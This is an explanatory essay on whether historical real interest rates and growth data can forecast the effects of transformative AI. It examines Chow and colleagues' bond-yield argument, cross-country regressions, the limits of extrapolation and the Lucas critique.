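# Can past interest rates and growth predict the economic effects of transformative AI?

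## What is being predicted, and from what data?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or the human situation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No modern economy has gone through a change of that size, so economists forecast its effects using data from more ordinary times. Some use past interest rates, which depend partly on what savers and borrowers believe about the future, and others use past economic growth. Nearly all of these data come from economies that grew by a few percent a year or less, whereas the forecasts involve growth of 10 to 30 percent a year or, in the worst case, human extinction.

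Much of the debate about interest rates goes back to an argument that the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made in an online essay in January 2023 and again that November in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argued that the prospect of either very rapid growth or extinction would push up long-term interest rates. Because rates were low at the time, they concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades or were badly wrong.

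### Real interest rates

A real interest rate is the stated, or nominal, rate minus expected inflation. If a bank pays 5 percent on a one-year deposit and the saver expects prices to rise by 3 percent, the real rate is about 2 percent, so the saver expects to be able to buy about 2 percent more at the end of the year.

Most bonds pay fixed sums of money, so economists have to estimate how much inflation buyers expected in order to calculate the real interest rate. Different estimates can give quite different rates. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when US prices had risen 3.7 percent over the previous year but professional forecasters expected only 2.7 percent for the year ahead. A researcher who forecasts inflation from past inflation gets a real rate one percentage point lower than one who uses the survey, which is a large error when real rates are often only 1 or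 2 percent.

Inflation-linked bonds avoid most of this problem. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are close to real interest rates without anyone having to forecast inflation. The US Treasury has issued them since 1997 as TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), and British data go back to 1985. The yields still differ slightly from real interest rates because investors want compensation for the risk that real rates will move while they hold the bond, inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell quickly than ordinary government bonds, and some carry a guarantee against falling prices. Chow and colleagues judge these distortions to be modest.

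A related quantity is the natural rate, or r*, which is the short-term real interest rate that economists expect once temporary shocks have passed. It can't be observed directly, so economists have to estimate it. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) compares estimates from surveys of forecasters, models of output and inflation, and models of bond prices. Many US estimates have risen by roughly 1 percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline, but any single estimate is highly uncertain.

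The length of the loan matters too. When a central bank raises its policy rate, real rates rise and growth slows, so over a year or two high real rates tend to come with low growth. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the theory predicts the reverse, because people who expect high growth drive real rates up. The AI argument therefore concerns bonds that run for ten to fifty years.

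### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Holden Karnofsky proposed the comparison with the industrial revolution in 2016 as an informal definition of transformative AI. It is too loose to calculate with, so Chow and colleagues split it into two cases. In the first, aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what people want, causes world output to grow by more than 30 percent a year. In the second, unaligned AI causes human extinction.

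The 30 percent threshold follows a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, which defined explosive growth as world output growing at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the modern rate. An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth. Chow and colleagues offer the threshold as a rough approximation, since nobody has a sound basis for a precise one.

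*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) defines transformative AI more broadly, as any AI technology with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. An AI that raised growth to 5 percent a year for several decades would plausibly meet this definition, even though such growth is far from explosive. Evidence against explosive growth is therefore not necessarily evidence against transformative AI in this broader sense.

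### Why the future moves interest rates today

People generally prefer a steady standard of living to a lean year followed by a lavish one, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little. So they save less or borrow more when they expect to be richer later, which economists call consumption smoothing. For example, someone about to start a much better-paid job has little reason to save this year. If nearly everyone expects to be richer, nearly everyone wants to save less or borrow more. But every borrower needs a lender, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

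The prospect of extinction also reduces saving. People who expect to die next year have no reason to save except to provide for heirs, and extinction would leave no heirs. In the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 31, 2026), Halperin said that a smaller supply of savings raises the interest rate, just as a smaller supply of apples raises their price. He added that greater demand for savings also raises the rate, because companies that expect to profit from AI borrow heavily to build data centers.

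Economists put the saver's side of this into a short formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the consumption growth rate people expect over that period. ρ (rho) is impatience plus the yearly chance of death. The growth coefficient θ (theta) is how many percentage points r rises when g rises by one percentage point.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend money for a year. If her consumption grows by g percent over the year, an extra dollar next year will be worth about θg percent less to her than a dollar now, because she will be richer. She discounts it by another ρ percent because she is impatient and might not live to spend it. She is just willing to lend when the interest rate r makes up for both discounts, which gives the rule r = ρ + θg.

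In the basic model, θ is one divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another when the interest rate changes. The literature uses different symbols for θ. In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues write r = ρ + σg, so their σ is the θ used here. In the November paper, σ is the elasticity and the rule is r = ρ + (1/σ)g, so θ is 1/σ. Andrews and Farboodi write γ and describe it as risk aversion, since one parameter in their model determines both people's attitude to risk and their willingness to shift spending between years.

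The standard example sets ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1. Growth of 2 percent then gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, which is not far from rates that rich countries have known. Growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. (Adding the terms is a slight approximation. Multiplying 1.30 by 1.01 gives 31.3 percent.)

The result depends heavily on θ, and economists do not agree on its value. The elasticities that Chow and colleagues describe as usual, between 0.2 and 2, correspond to a θ between 5 and 0.5, while their own regressions gave estimates from 0.2 to 1. With ρ at 1 percent throughout, the rule gives these real interest rates:

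| Expected growth | θ = 0.2 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 7% | 31% | 61% |

Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that growth of 10 percent or more would certainly raise interest rates a lot, but that growth of 5 percent would be hard to infer from them. The table supports the second claim better than the first. If θ is as low as 0.2, growth of 10 percent goes with a rate of only 3 percent, which would not look unusual to a bond investor. Only explosive growth gives an unusually high rate in every column.

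Extinction risk raises ρ. A yearly risk of 10 percent adds about 10 percentage points to the real interest rate, as much as 10 extra points of growth would when θ is 1. We therefore could not tell from a high rate alone whether investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction. This form of the rule also leaves out uncertainty about future growth, which lowers the rate.

### The argument from low rates

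In their essay, Chow and colleagues compared these predictions with actual bond yields. They report that the US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent. It had averaged 0.7 percent over the year and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent, so its buyers agreed to get back less purchasing power than they lent.

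Explosive growth could show up in such yields even if investors expected it to start decades from now. A long-term rate is roughly an average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the life of the bond. Suppose they were sure of 20 more years of 2 percent growth and then ten years of 30 percent. In the standard example, the 30-year real rate would be about 12 percent. Investors who gave this future only a modest probability would accept much less than 12 percent, so a low rate counts most strongly against confident forecasts that explosive growth will start soon. Chow and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, holding that markets decisively rejected the shortest timelines, those of ten years or less.

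Share prices are harder to interpret than real interest rates. The prospect of either extinction or rapid growth would raise real interest rates, but the effect on share prices is less clear. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth might raise both profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and those two effects could cancel.

Investors could be wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues favor the view that bond markets gather information well, so they treat low rates as evidence that it is a long way off. They also consider the possibility that markets are wrong, in which case anyone confident that it will arrive soon can borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates. They estimate that around $1 trillion is at stake in the US Treasury market alone.

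Rates have risen since. In the March 2026 interview, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms.

### The data and the event

Chow and colleagues mainly use inflation-linked yields from four countries: Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the United States since 1999. They match each yield with growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. They also compare nominal rates with nominal growth in 39 countries, over periods of up to 70 years. Real rates in these data never passed 5 percent, while in the standard example the rate under explosive growth is 31 percent. The data also cannot include any extinctions.

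A relationship's sample range is the span of values researchers used to estimate it. Within that range, a fitted line can be checked against neighboring cases. For example, the line through the four countries' data predicts growth of 2.6 percent a year from the US 10-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and 0.7 percent from the British rate of −0.2 percent. Both are ordinary growth rates, and both predictions can be checked after ten years. Extrapolation means applying the relationship to values outside the sample range. Extended in a straight line, the same relationship would pair growth of 30 percent with a real rate of roughly 28 percent. No observation is close to that point, and a curve that fitted the existing data just as well could pass far above or below it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line may not be reasonable for a change as large as transformative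 AI.

They concede that the correlation in their charts does not establish causation, because population growth slowed and retirement lengthened in the same decades, and both may have affected interest rates. They also rely on the Ramsey rule, which follows from assumptions about how people choose between spending now and spending later. Those assumptions are not tied to any particular growth rate. If an extra dollar is worth less to people who are richer, faster expected growth raises the real rate whether growth is 2 percent or 30 percent.

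This is a partial advantage. The reasoning gives the direction of the effect, but its size depends on θ, which economists estimate from the behavior of people whose incomes grew by a few percent a year. We can't tell from the formula whether the same value would hold for people who expected to be 14 times richer in a decade, and the question remains open.

Researchers use past data in two ways. Chow and colleagues use it to infer what investors expect. If history and theory together show how beliefs about growth and death move interest rates, then today's rates reveal what investors believe. This inference could be correct even if the investors turn out to be wrong. Other researchers forecast growth directly from long series of world output. They ask whether the record suggests that growth will continue as before or jump again as it did in the industrial revolution, when it rose roughly tenfold.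 The accuracy of these forecasts doesn't depend on bond prices.

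## Have high growth and high real interest rates gone together?

Over the past three decades, high ten-year real interest rates have generally gone together with high growth forecasts for the same ten years. But the link is loose, and studies that go back to the nineteenth century have found it weak or even negative. Some of this disagreement is about economics, but much of it is about how to measure a real interest rate.

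### Measuring real rates in 89 countries

In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues tested whether ten-year real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth over the next ten years. They first measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds from the four countries with the longest records and ten others, including France, Japan and Brazil. Many governments do not issue such bonds, so they also took ordinary ten-year bond yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the next ten years.

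Those forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveyed forecasters on 89 countries twice a year until 2014 and has surveyed them every quarter since. It also asks how fast they expect GDP and consumption to grow. The Ramsey rule is about consumption, but Chow and colleagues tried both because the spending of people who trade bonds may follow GDP more closely than it follows national consumption.

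A high yield can also mean that investors doubt a government will repay. To remove this effect, Chow and colleagues used the prices of credit default swaps, which are insurance contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. They had prices for 62 countries and turned them into a probability of default with this formula:

P = 1 − exp(−ST / (1 − R))

Here S is the yearly price of the insurance, T is the number of years, and R is the share of their money that lenders recover after a default, which Chow and colleagues assume to be 60 percent. If the insurance costs 1 percent a year, the chance of a default within ten years is 22 percent, or a little over 2 percent a year. Chow and colleagues subtract this yearly chance from the bond's yield.

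That probably subtracts too much. Lenders lose only 40 percent of their money in a default, so a 2 to 3 percent yearly risk of default costs them about 1 percent a year on average, which is the price of the insurance. The error would be largest for the riskiest governments. Many of these are in poorer countries that forecasters expect to grow fast, so the correction could make the link between interest rates and growth look weaker than it is. Chow and colleagues report that when they subtract the insurance price instead, the results are still significant and in the same direction.

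### About half a point of interest per point of growth

The regressions fit lines of the form r = α + βE(g), where r is the real interest rate and E(g) is the growth forecasters expect over ten years. In the basic model, β equals the growth coefficient θ.

Chow and colleagues fitted the lines in two ways. Regressions in levels compare real rates with growth forecasts across all countries and dates. Some countries have high rates for reasons unrelated to growth, which can look like an effect of growth in these regressions. Regressions in changes test whether a country's real rate rises when its own growth forecast rises, so anything permanent about the country cancels out. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions in changes more, because their correction for default risk makes the levels of real rates imprecise.

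| Comparison | Inflation-linked yields, expected GDP | Inflation-linked yields, expected consumption | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, expected GDP | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, expected consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change since the last survey | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

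All sixteen coefficients are positive, and fifteen are significant at the 5 percent level. The twelve coefficients from regressions in changes average 0.53. When forecasters raise their ten-year growth forecast for a country from 2 to 3 percent, its real rate typically rises by about half a percentage point, half the effect in the standard example where θ is 1. Individual estimates are imprecise. For example, the coefficient for the five-year change in inflation-linked yields and expected consumption is 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.90.

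The true effect could be larger than these averages. Bond prices depend on what investors expect, and the regressions use forecasters' survey answers as a noisy proxy for that. Noise in a proxy usually pushes the estimated coefficient toward zero.

The slopes fit the Ramsey rule better than the constants do. The constant α corresponds to ρ, which is impatience plus the risk of death and should be positive, but in the levels regressions α is about −2. Taken literally, the regression line for inflation-linked yields and expected GDP growth implies a real rate of about −0.9 percent for a country with 2 percent expected growth. The correction for default risk may partly explain this, or something other than growth may have held rates down.

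Expected growth also accounts for little of the variation in real rates. R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, is 0.21 and 0.27 for the inflation-linked yields in levels, 0.01 for the nominal yields in levels, and between 0.01 and 0.10 for the regressions in changes. Chow and colleagues calculated these figures after removing the most volatile observations, those where a growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys or a real rate by more than three points. With those observations included, the coefficients keep their signs and most remain significant.

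For actual rather than expected growth, Chow and colleagues found a correlation in four countries between inflation-linked yields and growth over the following ten years. They have less evidence than the number of points on their charts suggests, because they plot a point for every year and neighboring points share nine of their ten years of growth. Up to 2022, the British and Canadian records each contain only three decades that don't overlap, and the Australian and American records only two each. Even these ten decades aren't fully independent, because the four countries went through many of the same booms and slumps.

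### Does expected growth cause high rates?

A positive coefficient doesn't show that higher growth expectations cause higher rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test for causation using news about valuable new patents. If such news raises expected growth and affects interest rates in no other way, a rise in rates after it is evidence that growth expectations were responsible. In the 2023 paper, the section for this test contains only a short statement of the plan and the words "In progress". They nonetheless wrote in the abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates, a stronger claim than the regressions can support.

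A new version of the paper came out in June 2026 under the title *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Andrews and Farboodi summarize its evidence as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real interest rates and both expected and realized growth. They mention no causal test in their summary.

Population change is one alternative explanation for why growth forecasts and real interest rates move together. The surveys forecast a country's total GDP and consumption, but the Ramsey rule concerns how much richer each person will become. Forecasters expect slower total growth when a country's workforce is about to shrink. Such a country is also ageing, and people saving for retirement may be pushing its interest rates down. Growth forecasts and real rates would then fall together even if nobody's expected income had changed. This matters for AI because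 AI would raise growth through productivity, without adding workers who save for retirement.

### Studies that found a weak or negative link

In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2016), James Hamilton and colleagues studied the Federal Reserve's inflation-adjusted overnight rate, using US records going back to the nineteenth century and data from other countries. They concluded that the rate's relationship with trend growth was far less certain than most economists assumed.

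Claudio Borio and colleagues compared real interest rates with growth, demographics and other factors that should affect saving and investment, using data from 19 countries since 1870 (*Why So Low for So Long?*, working paper 2017, journal version 2022). Some of the expected relationships appeared in roughly the last 30 years of the data but did not hold over the whole period. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided instead with changes of monetary regime, the system under which central banks operate, such as the gold standard.

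In *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (2019), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West calculated long-run correlations between safe US real rates and more than 20 possible causes, using annual data mostly from 1890 to 2016. Real rates tended to be higher when total hours worked were growing faster, and lower when people aged 40 to 64, who save a lot, made up more of the population. But real rates were not positively correlated with productivity growth.

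The last of these results is the biggest problem for the AI argument. If real rates move with the demographic part of growth but not the productivity part, a positive coefficient on total growth could mislead anyone who applies it to a productivity boom. Chow and colleagues' 2023 regressions can't rule this out because they don't separate the two parts.

### Why the studies disagree

Andrews and Farboodi note that the earlier studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. Chow and colleagues make the point about inflation most forcefully. Borio and colleagues, and Lunsford and West, used past inflation to estimate what inflation people expected in years without surveys. The typical method is a rolling autoregression, which predicts next year's inflation from recent inflation and updates the formula as new data arrive.

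Such a method responds late when inflation changes direction. In the 1970s, for example, inflation sped up while growth slowed. If investors anticipated this before the formula reflected it, the formula would have underestimated expected inflation and so overestimated real rates, making high real rates appear alongside low growth. The error could also run the other way, since investors can adjust more slowly than a formula. In either case, the measured relationship would partly reflect surprises about inflation.

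Default risk causes a similar problem in old data, because nineteenth-century governments were often less reliable borrowers than the American or British governments are today. Lenders also charge a higher rate for the risk of unpredictable inflation when a bond pays fixed sums. Rates that include these premiums can fall for decades merely because governments and currencies have become safer.

The length of the loan also helps explain the disagreement. Over a year or two, a central bank that pushes the real rate above the natural rate slows the economy, so high rates come with low growth. But when a central bank cuts rates in response to a recession, low rates come with low growth. A study of short-term rates will include both kinds of episode, and its result will depend on which was more common in its sample.

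Most of this averages out over ten years, the horizon the theory is about, so ten-year yields are the fairer test. For recent decades, I would give more weight to Chow and colleagues' measurements than to the older ones.

But the better measurements cover a much shorter period. British inflation-linked yields begin in 1985 and the surveys around 1990, so nearly all of the data come from one long decline in real rates that ended around 2020. Two things that drift downward for 30 years will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Borio and colleagues found that the expected relationships appear in recent decades, so they could accept Chow and colleagues' correlations and still doubt that those correlations are permanent. The regressions in changes partly address the problem of shared drift, because a slow drift has little effect on changes from one survey to the next. They can't show how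 the relationship would behave under a different monetary system.

Some odd evidence suggests that central banks influence even long-term real rates. Sebastian Hillenbrand found in 2025 that nearly all of the decline in long-term US Treasury yields before the pandemic occurred within three-day windows around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch found the same pattern in inflation-linked yields. Between July 1997 and the end of 2019, the ten-year inflation-linked yield fell by an average of 0.0067 percentage points a day on the 558 days inside the windows, a total of about 3.7 points. It barely changed on average on the other 5,055 days.

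In standard theory, monetary policy can't change real interest rates permanently, so Hillenbrand suggested that investors were learning from the Federal Reserve about trends it did not control. If slower growth was one of those trends, it could still be the underlying cause of the fall in rates. The pattern did not hold after 2020, when yields rose but not around the Fed's meetings.

### What else moved interest rates

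Economists who study how r* changes over decades often treat it as the interest rate that balances the wealth people want to hold with the assets available, such as company shares, buildings and government bonds. If people want to hold more wealth and the supply of assets doesn't keep up, asset prices rise and interest rates fall.

Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, used a model of this kind to explain why real rates fell in the advanced economies after 1970. In the model, r* falls from about 5 percent in 1970 to about 0.6 percent in 2025 and roughly zero in the long run. Slower growth and demographic change are both important causes of the fall. People who expect a longer retirement accumulate more wealth, and the growing supply of savings pushes rates down.

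Rachel also points to a rise in the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. When investors demand more for taking risks, they accept less on safe bonds, and in the model the safe rate falls by nearly as much as the premium rises. Government bond yields could therefore have fallen a lot with no change in expected growth. Higher markups (the gap between firms' prices and their costs) lower r* at first but later raise it. Rising inequality can also lower rates, because richer households save more of their income. The model leaves this out, but other studies Rachel cites attribute a fall of around 1 point over 30 years to it.

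*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of the United States since 1950. It attributes the growth in demand for assets to ageing, inequality, foreign purchases of US assets and slower productivity growth. According to the blog Silicon Continent, the paper finds that demand for assets rose by 415 percent of GDP while supply rose by 31 percent, and estimates that the productivity slowdown since the 1950s lowered the real interest rate by 1.18 percentage points.

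The comparison with the regressions depends on how far productivity growth fell. If it fell by 2 points, the estimate implies a coefficient of about 0.6, close to Chow and colleagues' average. If it fell by only 1 point, the coefficient is about 1.2, above all sixteen of their estimates.

Part of the effect may also come from a shift in income toward younger workers. When productivity grows faster, young workers earn more relative to retired people, and the young hold less wealth for each dollar they earn. The demand for assets then falls relative to the size of the economy, and interest rates rise, even if nobody borrows in expectation of higher future income. A coefficient from past data may therefore combine this effect with consumption smoothing, so it need not equal θ.

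In a published discussion of Rachel's paper, Auclert (2025) said that the two papers mostly agree despite their very different approaches. Their agreement is reassuring about the list of causes, but it is weaker evidence for the link between growth and r*, because slower growth lowers r* by assumption in Rachel's model. The model gives the size of that effect if the theory is right. Some well-known statistical estimates of r* have the same problem. They infer r* from output and inflation using a version of the Ramsey rule, so plotting them against growth would show a link that is built into the method.

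Government debt tends to raise interest rates, whereas ageing lowers them, because new bonds add to the supply of assets, but the measured effect is small. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a survey of the research in which a lasting deficit increase of 1 percent of GDP raises long-term real yields by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. Even a lasting increase of 5 percent of GDP would then add at most 0.3 points. But debt has risen in many countries while growth slowed, so it may have hidden part of any fall in rates that slower growth caused.

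### From interest rates back to growth

The regressions predict interest rates from expected growth, but the argument about AI requires using interest rates to infer what investors expect. These two inferences give different answers when growth and interest rates are only weakly related, because a high rate may have some other cause.

We can work out the reverse slope from the published results because, in a regression with one explanatory variable, the slope and its reverse multiply to give R². For inflation-linked yields and expected consumption in levels, the slope is 0.65 and R² is 0.27, so a real rate one point higher goes with expected growth about 0.4 points higher. For five-year changes, the slope is 0.63 and R² is 0.10, which gives less than 0.2 points. The line through the four-country chart is steeper, at about one point of later growth per point of interest, but it is based on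 those ten separate decades.

Modern data support a positive link between expected growth and long-term real interest rates in economies growing by a few percent a year. Real rates are probably about half a percentage point higher for each additional point of expected growth. The data don't establish that productivity growth raises real rates, or that the link survives a change of monetary regime. A one-point rise in real yields is also weak evidence about growth expectations, because ageing, demand for safe assets and changes in risk premiums can each move rates by a similar amount.

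Chow and colleagues accept that many other factors affect real rates, but they argue that an increase in growth as large as the one they associate with transformative AI would outweigh them. With a coefficient of 0.5, an extra 10 percentage points of expected growth would raise the real rate by 5 points, as much as the whole decline in Rachel's model since 1970. However, this calculation extrapolates well beyond the range of the sample.

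## How far can a fitted relationship be carried beyond its data?

Suppose investors came to expect growth of 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent. To predict the effect on real interest rates from past data, we would have to multiply a regression coefficient by 28. That coefficient would come from a sample that excludes any change of more than half a percentage point in a growth forecast between surveys. Any error in the coefficient would also be multiplied by 28, and the coefficient might be different for such a large change in expected growth.

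### How errors grow with distance

Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to n observations of some variable x and uses it to predict a new case at x₀. The variance of the prediction error is

Var = s² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here s² is the variance of the observations around the line, and x̄ is the sample average of x. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the scatter of the new case itself, 1/n represents uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope. The slope term is small near x̄, but it grows with the square of the distance from x̄ while the other two stay fixed, so it dominates far from the data.

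Chow and colleagues regressed five-year changes in inflation-linked yields on changes in expected consumption growth and found a coefficient of 0.63, with a standard error of 0.14. A 28-point rise in expected growth would then raise the real rate by 28 × 0.63, or about 18 points. The standard error of that prediction is 28 × 0.14, or 3.9 points, so the 95 percent range is roughly 10 to 25 points.

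That range covers only the error in the slope. If a typical five-year change in the growth forecasts was half a point, the published results imply that s is about 0.9 points. At this distance, including the rest of the formula then widens the range by only about 0.2 points at each end.

A rise of 10 points would still be enormous, since real rates in the four-country data never passed 5 percent. So the range would be informative despite its width, if the standard error is right and the relationship is a straight line.

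### Overlapping decades and similar countries

The standard error is probably too small, because many of the regression's 183 observations cover almost the same events. The surveys come out at least twice a year, so a country's successive five-year changes share at least four and a half years. Events common to many countries reduce the independent information further, as in the four-country chart.

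Chow and colleagues use Newey-West standard errors, which allow for correlation between successive errors, but the correction seems to have made almost no difference in this regression. With 183 independent observations, a slope of 0.63 and an R² of 0.10 would imply a standard error of about 0.14, the same as the published figure. In the matching regression for nominal yields, the correction raised the standard error from about 0.09 to 0.21. Newey-West corrections tend to be too small when the overlap between observations is long compared with the sample, and in their usual form they ignore correlation between countries.

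If the 183 observations contained only as much information as 46 independent ones, the standard error would double to 0.28. The table shows the effect at different distances.

| Rise in expected growth | Predicted rise in real rate | 95% range, standard error 0.14 | 95% range, standard error 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| 3 points | 1.9 | 1.1 to 2.7 | 0.2 to 3.5 |
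| 8 points | 5.0 | 2.8 to 7.2 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| 28 points | 17.6 | 10 to 25 | 2 to 33 |

With the larger standard error, the data would still support a positive link between growth and interest rates. But the estimate of how much rates would rise under explosive growth would be very imprecise, ranging from 2 to 33 points.

### Curves that agree at 5 percent and part at 30

The prediction formula assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. Consider four made-up relationships between expected growth g and the real rate r, both in percent:

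- a straight line, r = 1 + 0.6g
- a curve that levels off, r = 0.9 + 7.7(1 − e^(−g/10))
- a curve that steepens, r = 1.125 + 0.4g + 0.04g²
- a curve that turns down, r = 0.875 + 0.8g − 0.04g²

| Expected growth | Straight line | Levels off | Steepens | Turns down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 4.9% |
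| 30% | 19.0% | 8.2% | 49.1% | −11.1% |

For growth between 0 and 5 percent, every curve is within 0.13 percentage points of the straight line. Real observations scatter far more widely than that, so no test on existing data could tell the four apart. At 30 percent growth, their predicted interest rates differ by 60 percentage points. Extrapolating to 10 percent growth is much less risky, since the predicted rates there range from 4.9 to 9.1 percent.

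Theory can rule out some of these curves. In the basic model, the exact relationship is 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ, which is nearly straight when θ is close to 1. When θ is 2 and ρ is 1 percent, growth of 30 percent gives a real rate of 71 percent. The simpler Ramsey rule gives 61 percent.

Uncertainty causes a larger departure from the straight line. Suppose investors see a 90 percent chance that growth will average 1.8 percent over the next decade and a 10 percent chance that it will average 30 percent. Their expected growth is 2.8 points higher than if they had ruled out the boom. With θ at 1, a straight line would therefore add 2.8 points to the ten-year real rate, but the theory adds only about 1 point. In a boom, the bond's owner would already be rich, so its payment would be almost worthless to them. A 10 percent chance of that can lower the bond's price by at most about 10 percent,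 which raises its yield by roughly 1 point a year over ten years.

### Causes that were small in the sample

The coefficient from a regression on growth alone also includes the effects of anything that tends to move with growth. Suppose some omitted cause raises the real rate by γ points per unit, and rises by δ units for each point of expected growth in the sample. The estimated coefficient will then be close to θ + γδ instead of θ.

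Ageing could produce such an error. If θ were really 0.3 and slower ageing accounted for the rest of the 0.63, a productivity boom that left the age structure unchanged would raise real rates by about 8 points, less than half the original prediction. If instead rising government debt had hidden part of the effect of slower growth, θ might really be 1 and the rise would be 28 points. Neither error would spoil predictions as long as growth and the omitted cause kept moving together as they had in the past, but AI could change one without the other.

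Some influences are too small to measure in ordinary times but could become large. In a version of the Ramsey rule that Chow and colleagues give, uncertainty lowers the real rate by θ²/2 times the variance of consumption growth. If θ is 1 and consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the reduction is 0.02 points, too small for any regression to detect. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the reduction is 4.5 points.

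Economists may also have missed some of the influences. The rise of about 1 percentage point in the US natural rate since 2020 is a recent example. Christensen and Rudebusch measured how estimates of the natural rate changed around the time of news about government budgets, AI and monetary policy. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the increase, and news about AI and monetary policy accounted for none of it. These results leave most of the increase unexplained, though Christensen and Rudebusch caution that the sample is short and that they may have misclassified some events.

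### What rates at the end of 2022 implied

Chow and colleagues used real interest rates at the end of 2022 to forecast average growth of 2.6 percent in the United States and 0.7 percent in Britain. They said this meant taking the regression "far too seriously", but they also concluded that such growth was clearly incompatible with aligned transformative AI arriving within the decade.

Both interest rates lie within the sample range, so this calculation avoids the 28-fold multiplication. But an ordinary decade of growth followed every real rate in the data, high or low. Even at a real rate of 5 percent, the top of the range, predicted growth is only about 6 percent. To conclude that investors did not expect explosive growth, we need to know what the rate would have been if they had, and the chart contains no case in which they did.

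Predicted growth of 2.6 percent could also be an average over very different futures, such as a 3 percent chance of 30 percent growth and 1.8 percent growth otherwise. In the theory with θ at 1, even an 8 percent chance of 30 percent growth would be consistent with the same interest rate, because an uncertain boom raises the rate less than the straight line implies.

In the same essay, Chow and colleagues warned that the relationship might not stay linear and noted that the historical data could not show investors' beliefs about the full range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI. They therefore also used a nonlinear theoretical model, which calculates the interest rate implied by a given AI forecast.

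### The Lucas critique

So far, the problem has been how to estimate a fixed relationship. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that the relationship itself changes when people's circumstances change, an argument economists now call the Lucas critique. Economists at the time fitted equations for consumption, investment and prices to past data, then simulated a new policy by changing the policy variables and keeping the estimated coefficients. But the coefficients summarize decisions that depend on what people expect. If a new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, people will decide differently and the old coefficients will no longer apply.

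One of his examples concerns consumers who spend a fixed share of their permanent income, the steady income that would be worth as much as the income they expect to receive. If their income drifts unpredictably and also has temporary ups and downs, their best forecast of it is a weighted average of past incomes, with the most weight on recent years. An economist who observed them for long enough would find a stable equation that forecasts their spending well from current and past income.

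Now suppose these consumers learn that they will receive an extra payment every year that grows at a constant rate. They raise their spending at once because they expect the later payments. The old equation contains only current and past income, so it misses the effect of this expectation. Lucas showed that the error never fades, even after the payments have appeared in the data for many years.

His formula gives the size of the error. If consumers discount the future by 5 percent a year and the weights on past income halve with each year, the equation eventually predicts 61 percent of the extra spending when the payment grows by 2 percent a year, but only 23 percent when it grows by 4 percent. If the payment grows by more than about 5.3 percent a year, the formula no longer works, because the payments would have infinite value at an unchanged discount rate.

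A second example is the tax credit for investment. Earlier researchers estimated its effect by treating it as permanent, but a temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that if the credit typically lasted one year and followed five years without one, its effect would be about 4.5 times their estimate. In the most extreme case he considered, it would be about seven times their estimate.

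Lucas was writing about government policy, but his argument applies to any change that people can see coming, including an AI boom. The coefficients in the interest rate regressions depend on how households save for retirement, how governments borrow and how central banks respond to growth. Any of these groups might behave differently under 30 percent growth than they did under 2 percent.

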